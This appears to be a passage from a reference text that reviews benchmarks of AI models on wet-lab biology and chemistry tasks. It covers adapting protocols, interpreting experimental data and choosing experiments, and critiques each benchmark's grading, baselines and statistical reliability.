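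| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.6% | 62.3% |

The two columns use different questions, so their percentages are not comparable, but the models' rankings are. Claude Opus 5 leads by ten points at extending protocols and comes third at fixing them. Gaps of one or two points may be chance, but the reversal between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is larger than that, which suggests that a troubleshooting score is a poor substitute for a test of adaptation.

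### BenchBench-Protocol

The most detailed public test of changes to protocols is BenchBench-Protocol, from August 2026. It has 149 tasks from 96 published protocols in nine areas of wet-lab biology, mostly protein work, cell culture, cloning and imaging. Sivakumar and colleagues drew each question and rubric from a scientist's changes to a published protocol, then removed ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

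At least two reviewers then examined each task. All had a doctorate in a relevant field and at least three years' experience as scientists. They rated the question's relevance and soundness, the rubric's accuracy and depth, and the overall quality. A task stayed in the set only if it received one of the top two ratings on every criterion except the rubric's depth.

Every task comes from a modification, but few mainly test the ability to make one. Sivakumar and colleagues had a model label each task by the kind of judgement that carries the most weight in its rubric, then reviewed the labels.

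| Main judgement | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Finding what is missing or wrong in a plan | 38 |
| Interpreting a measurement or result | 35 |
| Explaining a failure and choosing a remedy or check | 29 |
| Deciding what to record | 23 |
| Specifying or adapting a procedure | 14 |
| Calculating a quantity | 6 |
| Proposing a follow-up experiment | 4 |

Only 81 of the 149 tasks (54%) are mainly about finding faults, explaining failures or adapting procedures, and the rest fall under other abilities in this reference. The troubleshooting tasks are more like real diagnosis than the planted-error tests are, because a good answer can name several probable causes and a step that would distinguish them.

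Nine models attempted each task ten times. They received the scientist's question, the published protocol and internet access, and ran at their highest reasoning settings. The table gives the average score for a single attempt and the average for the best of the ten.

| Model | Single attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
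| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

Claude Opus 5's score has a 95% confidence interval of 56.8% to 61.5%, so its lead is well outside the margin of error. The grader was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models. When Claude Opus 5 was the second grader, in the comparison described earlier, its own average rose by 10.6 points and the others' by 2.5 to 7.3, so it may favour its own style of answer. But it also came first when GPT-5.6 Terra graded, so self-preference doesn't account for its lead.

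The best-of-ten figures are an upper limit, because they count only the answer that scores highest on the rubric. They also change the ranking, because some models' answers vary more than others'. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same on one attempt, but Kimi K3 varies more and scores clearly higher over ten. That variation is a drawback for a user who reads only one answer.

Models did better at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion than at troubleshooting and adaptation. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute the weaker results to these tasks' reliance on tacit knowledge, an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. They base this explanation on an informal reading of failures. The adaptation score is an average over 14 tasks, so changing one or two could shift it noticeably.

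Singhal, who is Benchling's president and one of the benchmark's makers, writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that models accept a measurement without considering calibration, treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't, and miss small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. For example, labs often estimate how much DNA a sample holds by measuring how much ultraviolet light it absorbs. Leftover protein also absorbs some of that light, so a model that ignores the contamination will overestimate the DNA, and each later step that depends on the amount will be off.

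Sivakumar and colleagues state several limits. The model gives one answer and cannot ask which reagents or instruments the laboratory has, although real users would provide that information. Nobody tested the proposed changes in the laboratory, and the tasks were deliberately difficult. They also had no human experts attempt the tasks, and relied instead on reviewers' judgement that the questions were answerable. This judgement is weaker evidence than a human score, because a question can look easy to someone who has the rubric.

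The scores are also becoming dated. The cloning benchmark that Benchling's team published in October tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The August results are therefore better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what current models can do.

### When a different change would work just as well

A scientist's own edit is realistic, but other edits may also be good. Singhal notes that scientists adapt protocols to the instruments and reagents they have. Another laboratory might therefore solve the same problem differently, and a rubric based on one laboratory's edit could measure agreement with that laboratory instead of correctness.

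This could happen with the dye-based protein measurement from the first section. The new buffer contains a detergent that reacts with the dye. The laboratory in the records switched to a dye that tolerates detergent. Suppose a model's answer is to dilute the samples until too little detergent remains to affect the reading, which also works if the samples contain plenty of protein. Suppose also that the rubric gives this problem 4 of its 10 points, and that the answer meets all the other criteria. The answer scores 60% if the criterion is "switches to a detergent-tolerant dye" and 100% if it is "prevents the detergent from distorting the reading".

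The wording of each criterion determines what the score measures. The grader receives the criteria one at a time and has no web search or other tools, so it is unlikely to give credit for a sound alternative that the wording excludes.

The makers reply, reasonably, that the rubrics test whether an answer deals with the later steps that a change affects, which are often the same whichever solution a scientist picks. They removed ambiguous questions and had at least two experts check each rubric's scientific accuracy. Singhal also writes that the team worked to separate one laboratory's idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning. Typical failures include ignoring calibration or visible contamination, which is a mistake in any laboratory, so at least some of the missing credit reflects real errors.

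These safeguards reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A reviewer could rightly call "switches to a detergent-tolerant dye" accurate, because switching does work. That doesn't make it the only solution, and reviewers who see the recorded one first may not think of others. The recorded edit might not even be why a later experiment succeeded. Scientists often change several things between attempts, and a repeat can work simply because someone did it more carefully.

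Cloning tasks are easier to grade because the goal is an exact DNA sequence that a program can check. BenchBench-Cloning, by Sivakumar and colleagues, can therefore accept any valid route to that sequence. No comparable program can predict whether a modified staining protocol will give a clear image, so most protocol changes still need a rubric or a bench test.

The missing human baseline would also help here. Scientists who had not seen the rubrics could answer the tasks, and a separate group could judge which of their answers would work. If the workable answers averaged 95% on the rubrics, Claude Opus 5's 59.2% would mean that it makes many real mistakes. If they averaged 60%, the model might have lost much of its credit for using workable methods that the rubrics don't credit. Until someone runs such a test, the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages, because a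 criterion that reflects one laboratory's habits probably lowers all the models' scores by about the same amount.

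## Interpreting experimental data and answering research requests

Interpretation is the ability to say what a result shows and how far to trust it. It requires more than reading values off a figure, but it does not include deciding what to do next, such as whether to change a protocol.

Suppose a scientist checks the food-dye dilution by measuring how much light each tube absorbs, which rises in proportion to the amount of dye. The scientist also measures a tube of plain water.

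| Tube | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.003 | 0.103 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Someone who reports that tube 4 gave 0.004 has read the data but not yet interpreted it. Interpretation starts with subtracting the water's reading of 0.003, which leaves 1.000, 0.100 and 0.010 for the first three tubes, so the dye falls about tenfold from each of these to the next. Someone who ignored the water would compare 0.013 with 0.004 and wrongly conclude that the fourth dilution was only about threefold. If repeated readings of one tube vary by 0.002, the instrument can't distinguish the last two tubes from water. The data then neither confirm nor refute the last two dilutions, so the scientist can't conclude that the whole series is correct.

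Models do worse at deciding what to do next, such as whether to switch to a more sensitive instrument, than at identifying what something is. On Gamow LabBench, Reilly and colleagues found that agents met 47% of the identification criteria but only 21% of those that required a choice.

### Figures in published papers

FigQA2, the figure-reading part of LABBench2, has 101 questions. Like the table questions, each comes in three versions, which give the model an image of the figure, the whole paper, or neither. In the last version, the model has to find the paper. Laurent and colleagues told the question writers to make sure that only the figure contained the answer, so a model can't succeed by reading the main text.

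Models read tables better than figures, but their scores on both fall at each step. The best table scores are 0.95 when a model is given the image, 0.88 when it is given the whole paper, and 0.70 when it must search for the paper. Dividing 0.88 by 0.95 suggests that a model locates the right table in about 93% of papers, and dividing 0.70 by 0.88 suggests that it finds the right paper about 80% of the time. These estimates are rough because the best score on each version may come from a different model.

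FigQA2's default version requires a search, so a score reported without further detail may reflect skill at finding papers more than understanding of figures. Even the image version mostly tests reading, because the researchers who published the figure have already chosen the clearest example, labelled it and decided what it shows.

### Raw results from the bench

OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine wet-lab tasks, to test models on less tidy evidence. It worked with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, and took the tasks from real experiments. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, models receive gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. They have to read the data, notice errors and judge whether the evidence is enough to support a conclusion.

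The score is the average share of available points earned, so a partly correct answer gets credit. With a very high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%. This 22.9-point gain is too large to be due to chance in which tasks the makers picked. The margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points even if every answer had earned either all its points or none, which is the case where the averages vary most.

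One of GPT-6 Astra's remaining errors was in a task that used colony PCR, a quick test that copies a stretch of DNA from each bacterial colony and shows its length as a band on a gel. The model correctly saw two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong identities, so it picked the wrong colony.

The other failure was in reading the data. When asked to count the colonies on a plate, the model missed some and counted blank spots as others, and its total was about 12% too high. Errors of this kind can cancel out. If a plate has 100 colonies, a model that misses 10 and counts 10 blank spots still reports 100. A grader that checked only the total would give that model full marks, although it would be unreliable for choosing which colonies to pick.

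OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't mean models can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. It says they could improve at interpreting images, checking controls and applying the context of the experiment.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a chemistry benchmark that includes a human comparison. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience used original records to write its 756 questions, 664 on organic synthesis and the rest on materials science. Each question describes the experiment so far and supplies evidence such as a photograph or a spectrum. The model has to judge the state of the experiment, explain a likely cause or choose the next operation, so the score combines interpretation with some decision-making. Two model graders mark each answer from 0 to 3 against a rubric.

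Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. On a subset of 100 questions, which people also answered, the results were:

| Group or model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five participants at PhD level | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% |
| Five undergraduates | 31.0% |

Compared with the human scores, 43.7% looks close to what a trained chemist achieves on the same rubric, although five people are too few to establish that level precisely. Without that comparison, it would look like a failure. The models are also no longer the newest.

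Li and colleagues then replaced the images in this subset with mismatched ones. The eight models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models were therefore using the images, but they kept about half of their score without the right ones. Some of their score evidently comes from the written context and general knowledge of chemistry. That share could be more than half, because a wrong image can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information.

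The two graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models tested, so they could have favoured their own answers. Two experts regraded a sample of answers, and their average scores differed from the automatic ones by less than 1.5 percentage points in every category. But all the answers in the sample came from Claude Opus 4.7, so the check didn't test for this bias.

It is unclear how much harder raw data is to interpret than published images. Comparing scores on FigQA2 and BioBasicsBench doesn't answer this, because the two benchmarks differ in both their questions and their grading. A better test would give a model the same question twice, once with the published image and once with all the raw images from which the authors chose it.

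### Conclusions that stay within the evidence

A model can read an image correctly and still conclude too much from it. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure whether models draw only conclusions that the data support. The benchmark, first released in August 2026, has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts adapted the questions from published papers and their own experimental data, and included evidence such as gels, spectra and microscope images. The researchers revised or removed any question that a model could answer from the text alone.

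The updated results cover 28 models, with accuracy from 16.3% to 54.9%. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 53.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 53.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to rank the top three reliably. Refusals count as wrong answers, which lowers the Claude models' scores because they refuse some biochemistry questions.

Models trained specifically for science averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for general-purpose models. However, all four specialised models belong to the Intern-S series, so this is evidence about one model family rather than about scientific training in general.

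Han and colleagues also let eleven models search the web, and ten of these could run code as well. The best accuracy rose only to 56.1%. Tools helped far more on LABBench2, where many answers are in papers or databases that a model can look up. *Science Edge Evaluation* already gives the model the evidence, so a search mostly adds background.

It is less certain that the benchmark measures what its makers intended. They object that a test with a single correct answer can't distinguish a careful conclusion from one that goes beyond the data but happens to be right. But their own grader also marks only the final answer, by comparing it with a reference. The score can therefore penalise overreach only when it leads to a different answer. In the dye example, a question could detect overreach by offering both "all the dilutions were tenfold" and "the data do not test the last two" as options.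 If the question asked only whether the second dilution was tenfold, someone who believed that all five were would still get full marks.

The set also includes plain measurement and image-processing tasks. An accuracy of 54.9% therefore measures how often a model answers correctly from experimental evidence, but not how often it exaggerates.

### Whole research requests

Scientists usually send a model files with a broad request, such as to analyse the data and recommend a treatment, rather than asking it only to interpret one image. LifeSciBench, released in June 2026, covers such requests in seven workflows: handling evidence, analysis, design and optimization, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, scientific communication, and translation (connecting laboratory findings to the treatment of patients). More than half the tasks come with files, and the models may search the web.

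Liu and colleagues reported the mean score and the pass rate, which requires 70% of the points, for five models.

| Model | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

On 171 of the 750 tasks, no model passed even once. These tasks may be very hard, or their rubrics may require points that a good answer needn't contain. OpenAI had 453 scientists who had not written any of the tasks rate their quality on four questions, and over 96% of the ratings on each question were favourable. These ratings show that scientists find the tasks realistic, but they don't measure how well scientists would score on them.

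Results vary greatly with the kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of translation tasks but only 30.3% of analysis tasks and 30.7% of design, optimization and prediction tasks. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or links. OpenAI attributes this gap to the difficulty of extracting information from complex figures and large files. That is likely, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the ones with files may also be harder in other ways. FigQA2 avoids this problem by asking the same question in each version.

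The pass rate was lowest, at 14.8%, on tasks that require a numerical answer. The grading may be part of the reason, as OpenAI acknowledges, because an answer can lose most of its points for a small calculation error. An explanation with a similar error might lose only a few.

K-Bench, from August 2026, uses 178 requests that users sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial scientific agent. Brueckner and colleagues copied the first message of each session word for word and included any attached files, which 70% of the sessions had. Of the requests, 59 concern the life sciences, 59 medicine, 43 the physical sciences, engineering and computing, and 17 chemistry, drugs and materials. In a typical request, a scientist might send gene activity measurements and ask which genes differ between groups and whether a difference between batches of samples is real. The models worked on a computer, using web search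 and code they wrote, so K-Bench tests dry-lab work, some of it on wet-lab data.

Three language models graded each of the 1,602 runs on eight qualities, after reading the run and opening any files it produced. On their ten-point scale, an 8 means work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, with a 95% interval of 7.80 to 8.23. However, two of the three graders scored Claude Opus 5 higher, and zero, one or two models reached 8, depending on the grader. K-Bench therefore can't establish whether any model meets the standard. It also has no human baseline, and no scientist confirmed that work these graders scored 8 is acceptable.

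All nine models scored lower on scientific accuracy, which averaged 6.22, than on communication, which averaged 7.33. The graders may simply be more generous about writing than about science. But the most frequent specific fault was overclaiming, or asserting more than the work supported, which the graders found in 31.4% of their assessments. GPT-Rosalind showed a similar weakness on LifeSciBench, where it scored only 44.8% on tasks that required it to handle uncertainty and caveats. An exaggerated conclusion in a polished report is a worse failure than the average score suggests, because the polish makes the exaggeration harder to notice.

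### Pass rate and average score

The two figures that Liu and colleagues report can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose two models attempt ten tasks with a pass mark of 70%.

| | Scores on the ten tasks | Average | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% on every task | 65% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% on four, 30% on six | 58% | 40% |

Model A has the higher average score but passes no tasks. If the pass mark were 60%, A would pass all ten tasks and B would still pass only four. When many scores are close to the pass mark, the pass rate depends heavily on where the mark is set, and nothing about laboratory work favors setting it at 70%.

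The choice of metric also affects how fast models seem to improve. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind, the mean score on LifeSciBench rose by 11%, while the pass rate, calculated from the same answers, rose by 40%. When many answers fall just short of the 70% of points needed to pass, a few more points on each can produce many more passes.

Which figure is more useful depends on how the answer will be used. A scientist who intends to check and complete every answer might prefer Model A, which always completes about two-thirds of the task. Model B suits someone who needs finished answers and can recognise the four in ten that are good. For someone who can't, B could be the more dangerous choice, because the other six are bad.

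### Evidence that someone else collected

In all these benchmarks, someone has already chosen and collected the evidence. In the dye example, the hard part may have been thinking to measure plain water. A model that receives the water reading along with the five tubes doesn't have to think of it, and the inclusion of that reading is a hint that the background matters. The same applies to a gel that includes the right controls.

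Benchmark makers also select questions that come with enough evidence. In LabOPBench, reviewers revised or removed questions with insufficient evidence, and Han and colleagues checked that each of their questions had enough. This is necessary for fair marking, but it means that "these data can't answer the question" is seldom the right response to a whole question, though it often is in a laboratory. A model that always reaches a conclusion would lose few points on such tests, even though overclaiming was the leading fault in K-Bench. BioBasicsBench is an exception, because some of its points depend on judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

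Usually the model also can't ask for a repeat or another control. LifeSciBench allows one response, and K-Bench discards everything the user wrote after the first message. If the scientist had never measured the water, the best reply would be to ask for that reading before concluding anything about the fourth tube. A person at the bench could supply it in a minute, but on a test with one response the model has to draw a conclusion from the five readings it has. AISLE, a benchmark described later, lets models request new measurements from automated laboratories.

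## Choosing and designing the next experiment

Experimental design is the ability to choose observations that would distinguish between rival explanations at an acceptable cost. It includes deciding which experiment to run first and which controls it needs. Tests of interpretation give the model the results, so they do not measure this ability.

Suppose the last tube of a food-dye dilution is too dark, and the scientist considers two explanations equally likely. Either the pipette delivers more than its setting, or dye clings to the outside of the tip and gets into the next tube. The scientist could repeat the dilution with the same pipette, or use a rough balance to weigh the water it delivers.

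| Test | Positive result | Chance if the pipette is at fault | Chance if dye clings to the tip | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the dilution | Too dark again | 90% | 80% | 0.014 bits |
| Weigh the water | Too heavy | 80% | 30% | 0.19 bits |

Repeating the dilution will probably reproduce the problem, but the scientist would learn almost nothing because both explanations predict that result. Weighing is about 13 times as informative.

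The last column comes from a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If one of two explanations has probability p, the uncertainty between them is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty between two explanations is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain of a test is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the result. There is a 55% chance that the water is too heavy, a result that would raise the probability of a faulty pipette from 50% to 73% and leave 0.85 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise, that probability would fall to 22%, leaving 0.76 bits. The weighted average is 0.81 bits, so the expected information gain from weighing the water is about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. According to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), Lindley first proposed the measure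 in 1956.

The formula doesn't account for the time and money a test takes. A calibration service might settle the question and yield the full 1 bit, but if that takes a week, weighing is still the better first step. The formula also covers only the listed explanations. A scientist who realises that someone may have swapped two tubes has improved the investigation, but a calculation based on the old list can't show that improvement.

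### Benchmarks that score information gain

Few benchmarks score how much a proposed experiment would reveal, because doing so requires knowing how likely each result is under each explanation. *BoxingGym* (2025) is an early exception. It uses simulated worlds with known rules, so a program can estimate how informative each experiment would be.

EDB-Bio, the benchmark in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), uses real results instead. It draws on published data about drug effects in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need, and links between genetic variants and human traits. In one test, the model receives a hypothesis and a list of 16 related experiments with the results hidden. It picks one, receives its result and picks again.

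The first experiment yielded 0.023 bits of information on average when chosen at random and at most 0.062 bits when a language model chose it directly. A program that calculated the expected information gain of every option reached 0.155 bits. It took its probabilities from Ibis0, a model that Igoe and colleagues had trained to judge how likely a hypothesis is. When Ibis0 chose the experiment directly, it did no better than the other models, so good probabilities were not enough without the explicit calculation.

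The program's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest. A version of Ibis0 was also used to measure the information gained, which could favour a method that uses Ibis0 to choose experiments. The program was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 when scored by the probability given to the correct answer. The benchmark also treats all experiments as equally expensive.

### CloningQA

LABBench2 classifies CloningQA, the part with the lowest scores on its leaderboard, as experiment planning. Each of CloningQA's 14 tasks requires a plan for assembling a piece of DNA, with all the ingredients and steps. The tasks cover three standard families of cloning methods. A verifier simulates each plan and checks the product. The best score, 0.357, corresponds to five of the 14 tasks, so one more success would add about seven percentage points.

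By the definition above, this is closer to writing an elaborate procedure than to designing an experiment. The task fixes the goal and the family of methods, and any plan that reaches the target is correct. There are no rival explanations for the experiment to distinguish between.

The effect of the input format also suggests that the score depends on something other than design. Laurent and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had tools, the tasks appeared easier for them if the DNA sequences came in a file rather than in the prompt, probably because the sequences are often 3,000 letters or longer. The planning problem is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from handling the text.

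Many biologists would still call this work design, with some justification, because it takes foresight. An early choice of enzyme can rule out a later step. But a high score on CloningQA wouldn't show that a model can identify which construct is worth building. A closer test of that is the BenchBench-Cloning task that nearly every submission failed for lacking a control.

### Gamow LabBench

Gamow LabBench, released in September 2026, tests how well agents choose the next experiment. Its 20 tasks come from records of drug discovery and genomics, and the agent has to commit to a next step in each. The 406 grading criteria are based on what the laboratory decided. Each of five agents attempted every task once.

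| Agent | All criteria | 95% interval | Experiment-design criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34% to 48% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33% to 49% | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23% to 37% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23% to 34% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13% to 24% | 3% |

Seventy of the criteria concern experiment design, and GPT-6 Astra scores about 48% on the other 336. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The wider gap described earlier, 47% for identifying against 21% for choosing, also suggests that agents have more difficulty with choosing.

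Only 61 of the 406 criteria come from design tasks, and each task has 20 to 22 criteria, so the sample is just three design tasks. Criteria within a task can also be met or missed together. In one task, described below, GPT-6 Astra's score went from 4 to 15 out of 20 when it changed which experiment it ranked first. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents chose badly in these few cases than for any precise estimate of how often agents choose badly.

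It is also unclear how often the agents were wrong. There were 182 criteria that no agent met, either because they are very hard or because they reflect one laboratory's preferences, as could happen in BenchBench-Protocol. A score for human experts would help to settle this, but the announcement by Reilly and colleagues doesn't give one.

Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. In its announcement, the company says it can produce such tasks at scale and invites partners to get in touch, so it benefits if AI developers conclude that their models lack this skill. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication, which is difficult while the tasks remain private.

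### One added sentence

Reilly and colleagues checked whether the hard criteria were impossible to meet. They took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. The model then made the same decision as the laboratory in all five.

One of these tasks involved a compound that kills cells and strongly activates NF-κB, a signalling pathway. No experiment had tested whether the activation causes the deaths. Four of the five agents proposed such a test but ranked it second. The added sentence told GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect, and its score rose from 20% to 75%. In another task, all the agents judged DNA samples by the main peak in a measurement of fragment sizes and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut DNA beside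 it. An added sentence about considering the whole distribution corrected the choice, but the score rose only from 35% to 40%.

Five single runs are enough to show that the model could reach these decisions from the records. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if GPT-6 Astra had a 30% chance of making each decision correctly without help, it would get all five right only about once in 400 attempts. But five runs can't show how reliable the hints are, because hints that work only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about once in 20 attempts. Reilly and colleagues report no runs with an irrelevant extra sentence, so some of the improvement could come simply from prompting the model to look again.

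They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The NF-κB case supports a narrower conclusion. Most of the agents had already proposed the right test, so a rule for ranking the tests nearly gave away the answer. Knowing which rule to apply was a large part of the skill the task measured.

A more informative experiment would add the same general sentence about causes and bystanders to all 20 tasks. If scores rose across the set, a standing instruction could supply some of the missing ability. If hints worked only when the person writing them knew which evidence mattered, that person would still be doing much of the work of selecting evidence.

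### SciGym

A laboratory's records cover only what happened after the decision it made, but a simulation can also show what would have happened after a different one. Duan and colleagues built SciGym from 350 published mathematical models of biological systems, such as networks of chemical reactions in cells, and tested six language models on the 137 smallest of these systems.

The benchmark removes all the reactions from a system and replaces the names of the substances with random codes, so that a model can't rely on memory. The language model chooses starting amounts, receives data on how every substance changes over time and analyses the data with its own code. It has up to 20 rounds before it must submit its proposed reactions.

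The table shows the three larger models. The error measures how far the submitted system's curves are from the true ones, so lower is better. The other two columns are F1 scores for the reactions. The stricter score also requires the right modifiers, which are substances that change the speed of a reaction without being used up.

| Model | Error in the curves | Reactions | Reactions with modifiers |
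|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Scores fell steeply as the systems grew. The best models' error rose from about 0.1 with two reactions to 0.55 with ten, according to the project page for *SCIGYM* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In larger systems, models have far more possibilities to rule out within the same limit of 20 rounds. There are 12 ways for one substance to turn into another among four substances, and 132 among twelve.

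The submitted systems also often failed when the starting amounts changed. They fitted the data the model had collected but didn't capture the mechanism. The model's experiments may not have excluded the wrong mechanism, or they may have and the model didn't notice, so a low score could reflect poor design or poor analysis. Feeding the data from each model's experiments into the same analysis program could separate the two. Igoe and colleagues did something similar when they used one model to measure the information gained by every method.

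All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The effect of system size is more useful, because it shows that the average score on small systems can't predict performance on large ones.

### Whether models use the results

A model can run many rounds of experiments but ignore the results and keep testing guesses it would have made anyway. Researchers have disagreed about whether this happens. In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) had language models choose which genes to alter to find those that affect a trait such as cell growth. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their agent was on average 21% better at predicting the relevant genes than Bayesian optimization, a group of statistical methods for choosing each experiment based on the results so far.

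Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the agent was learning from its results by shuffling them among the genes. An agent that learns should do worse when the results are false. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 relevant genes, or hits, over five rounds of 128 genes with real results, and 54 with shuffled ones. Two small open models also did no worse with shuffled results. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models relied on prior knowledge.

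Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, challenged that conclusion with 800 simulated campaigns. They used only existing measurements of how switching off each of about 8,000 genes changes the appearance of cells. In each campaign, the agent chose ten batches of 100 genes to find those that affect one feature, such as the brightness of a stain in the nucleus. They ran ten campaigns for each combination of ten features and eight conditions.

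| What the agent received | Hits with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 |
| Real results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Real results, more detail and a running list of hypotheses | Not tested | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. Sonnet 4.6 found 44% more hits when given real results than when given none. This advantage disappeared when Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the results, so the agent was using the content of the results. Sonnet 4.5's gain was too small to be significant. About 45% of the genes it named after seeing results weren't among those available, and random picks replaced many of them. Its small gain may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than an inability to learn.

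The study doesn't show how much of the gain required scientific reasoning. Besides the results, the prompt contained a list of the most common beginnings of the hits' names and an instruction to look for similar names. Related genes often have similar names, so a simple program that tested genes with matching names might also have produced a gain. Wainrib and colleagues didn't include such a program. All 800 campaigns also used the same dataset, which gave the agent results without the noise of a real laboratory.

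In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested the same question at the biotechnology company Genentech with more models and 20 varied genetic screens. They scored each model by dividing the number of hits it found by the number expected from random choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 when it saw the results and 4.38 when it didn't, and the open model GLM-5.1 scored 4.00 and 3.65. Seeing the results thus raised the scores by about 8% and 10%, much less than the 44% in the earlier study. Gene families that are easy to exploit, or the extra help in the prompt, could explain the difference.

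Recent models evidently use feedback, but on the broader set of screens most of their success came from prior knowledge. Edwards and colleagues also trained a small specialised network on 1,349 earlier screens. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first three batches and the network chose the other seven, the score rose to 5.67. The language model's knowledge was most useful at the start, before there were many results to learn from.

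All these studies score agents on finding hits, which is a different goal from distinguishing between competing explanations. Once several members of a gene family have turned out to be hits, testing another member is a good way to raise the score, but it may teach little because the result is already expected. An agent could score well without ever proposing an experiment that would explain why the family matters.

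### What simulation gains and loses

Simulation lets researchers give an agent the same decision many times and compare each answer with a known truth. They can also deliberately give it false results, as in the shuffling tests. Each campaign by Wainrib and colleagues cost about $1.50 in model fees, whereas no laboratory could afford to test 1,000 genes 800 times. Gamow LabBench gave each agent only one attempt at each of 20 tasks, which is too few for much certainty about the results.

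Simulations usually leave out delay. SciGym returns results immediately, so there is no reason to plan ahead. If two real tests each take two weeks, a scientist may sensibly start both on the same day, even though the first result might make the second test unnecessary. A benchmark that rewards using fewer experiments would count the extra test as waste.

Benchmarks also often omit costs and failed runs. If 15% of the weighings in the pipette example failed for unrelated reasons and gave no result, the expected information gain would drop from 0.19 to 0.16 bits. A delicate experiment that usually fails could be a worse choice than a crude one that works. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which presents a system that chooses experiments to distinguish between hypotheses, lists noise, failures and costs among the things its simulators don't fully capture.

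A simulation can restore some of what benchmarks omit. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) presents Wellocate, a simulated search for the best variant of a protein. The agent has 60 measurements. Readings vary by about 7%, and about 15% of valid orders fail but still use up a measurement. A high reading may be luck, so the agent has to divide its measurements between new variants and repeat tests of promising ones.

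On a computer-generated set of variants, repeats made up 24% of the measurements chosen by a simple fixed rule. The share was 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and between 75% and 94% for the other three models. All five models ended with a worse variant than the rule did. On one set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different variants per campaign. Giving the three models that repeated most a list of untried variants reduced their repeats, so part of their difficulty was coming up with new variants to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and often relied on a single measurement, which would have done no harm in a simulation without noise.

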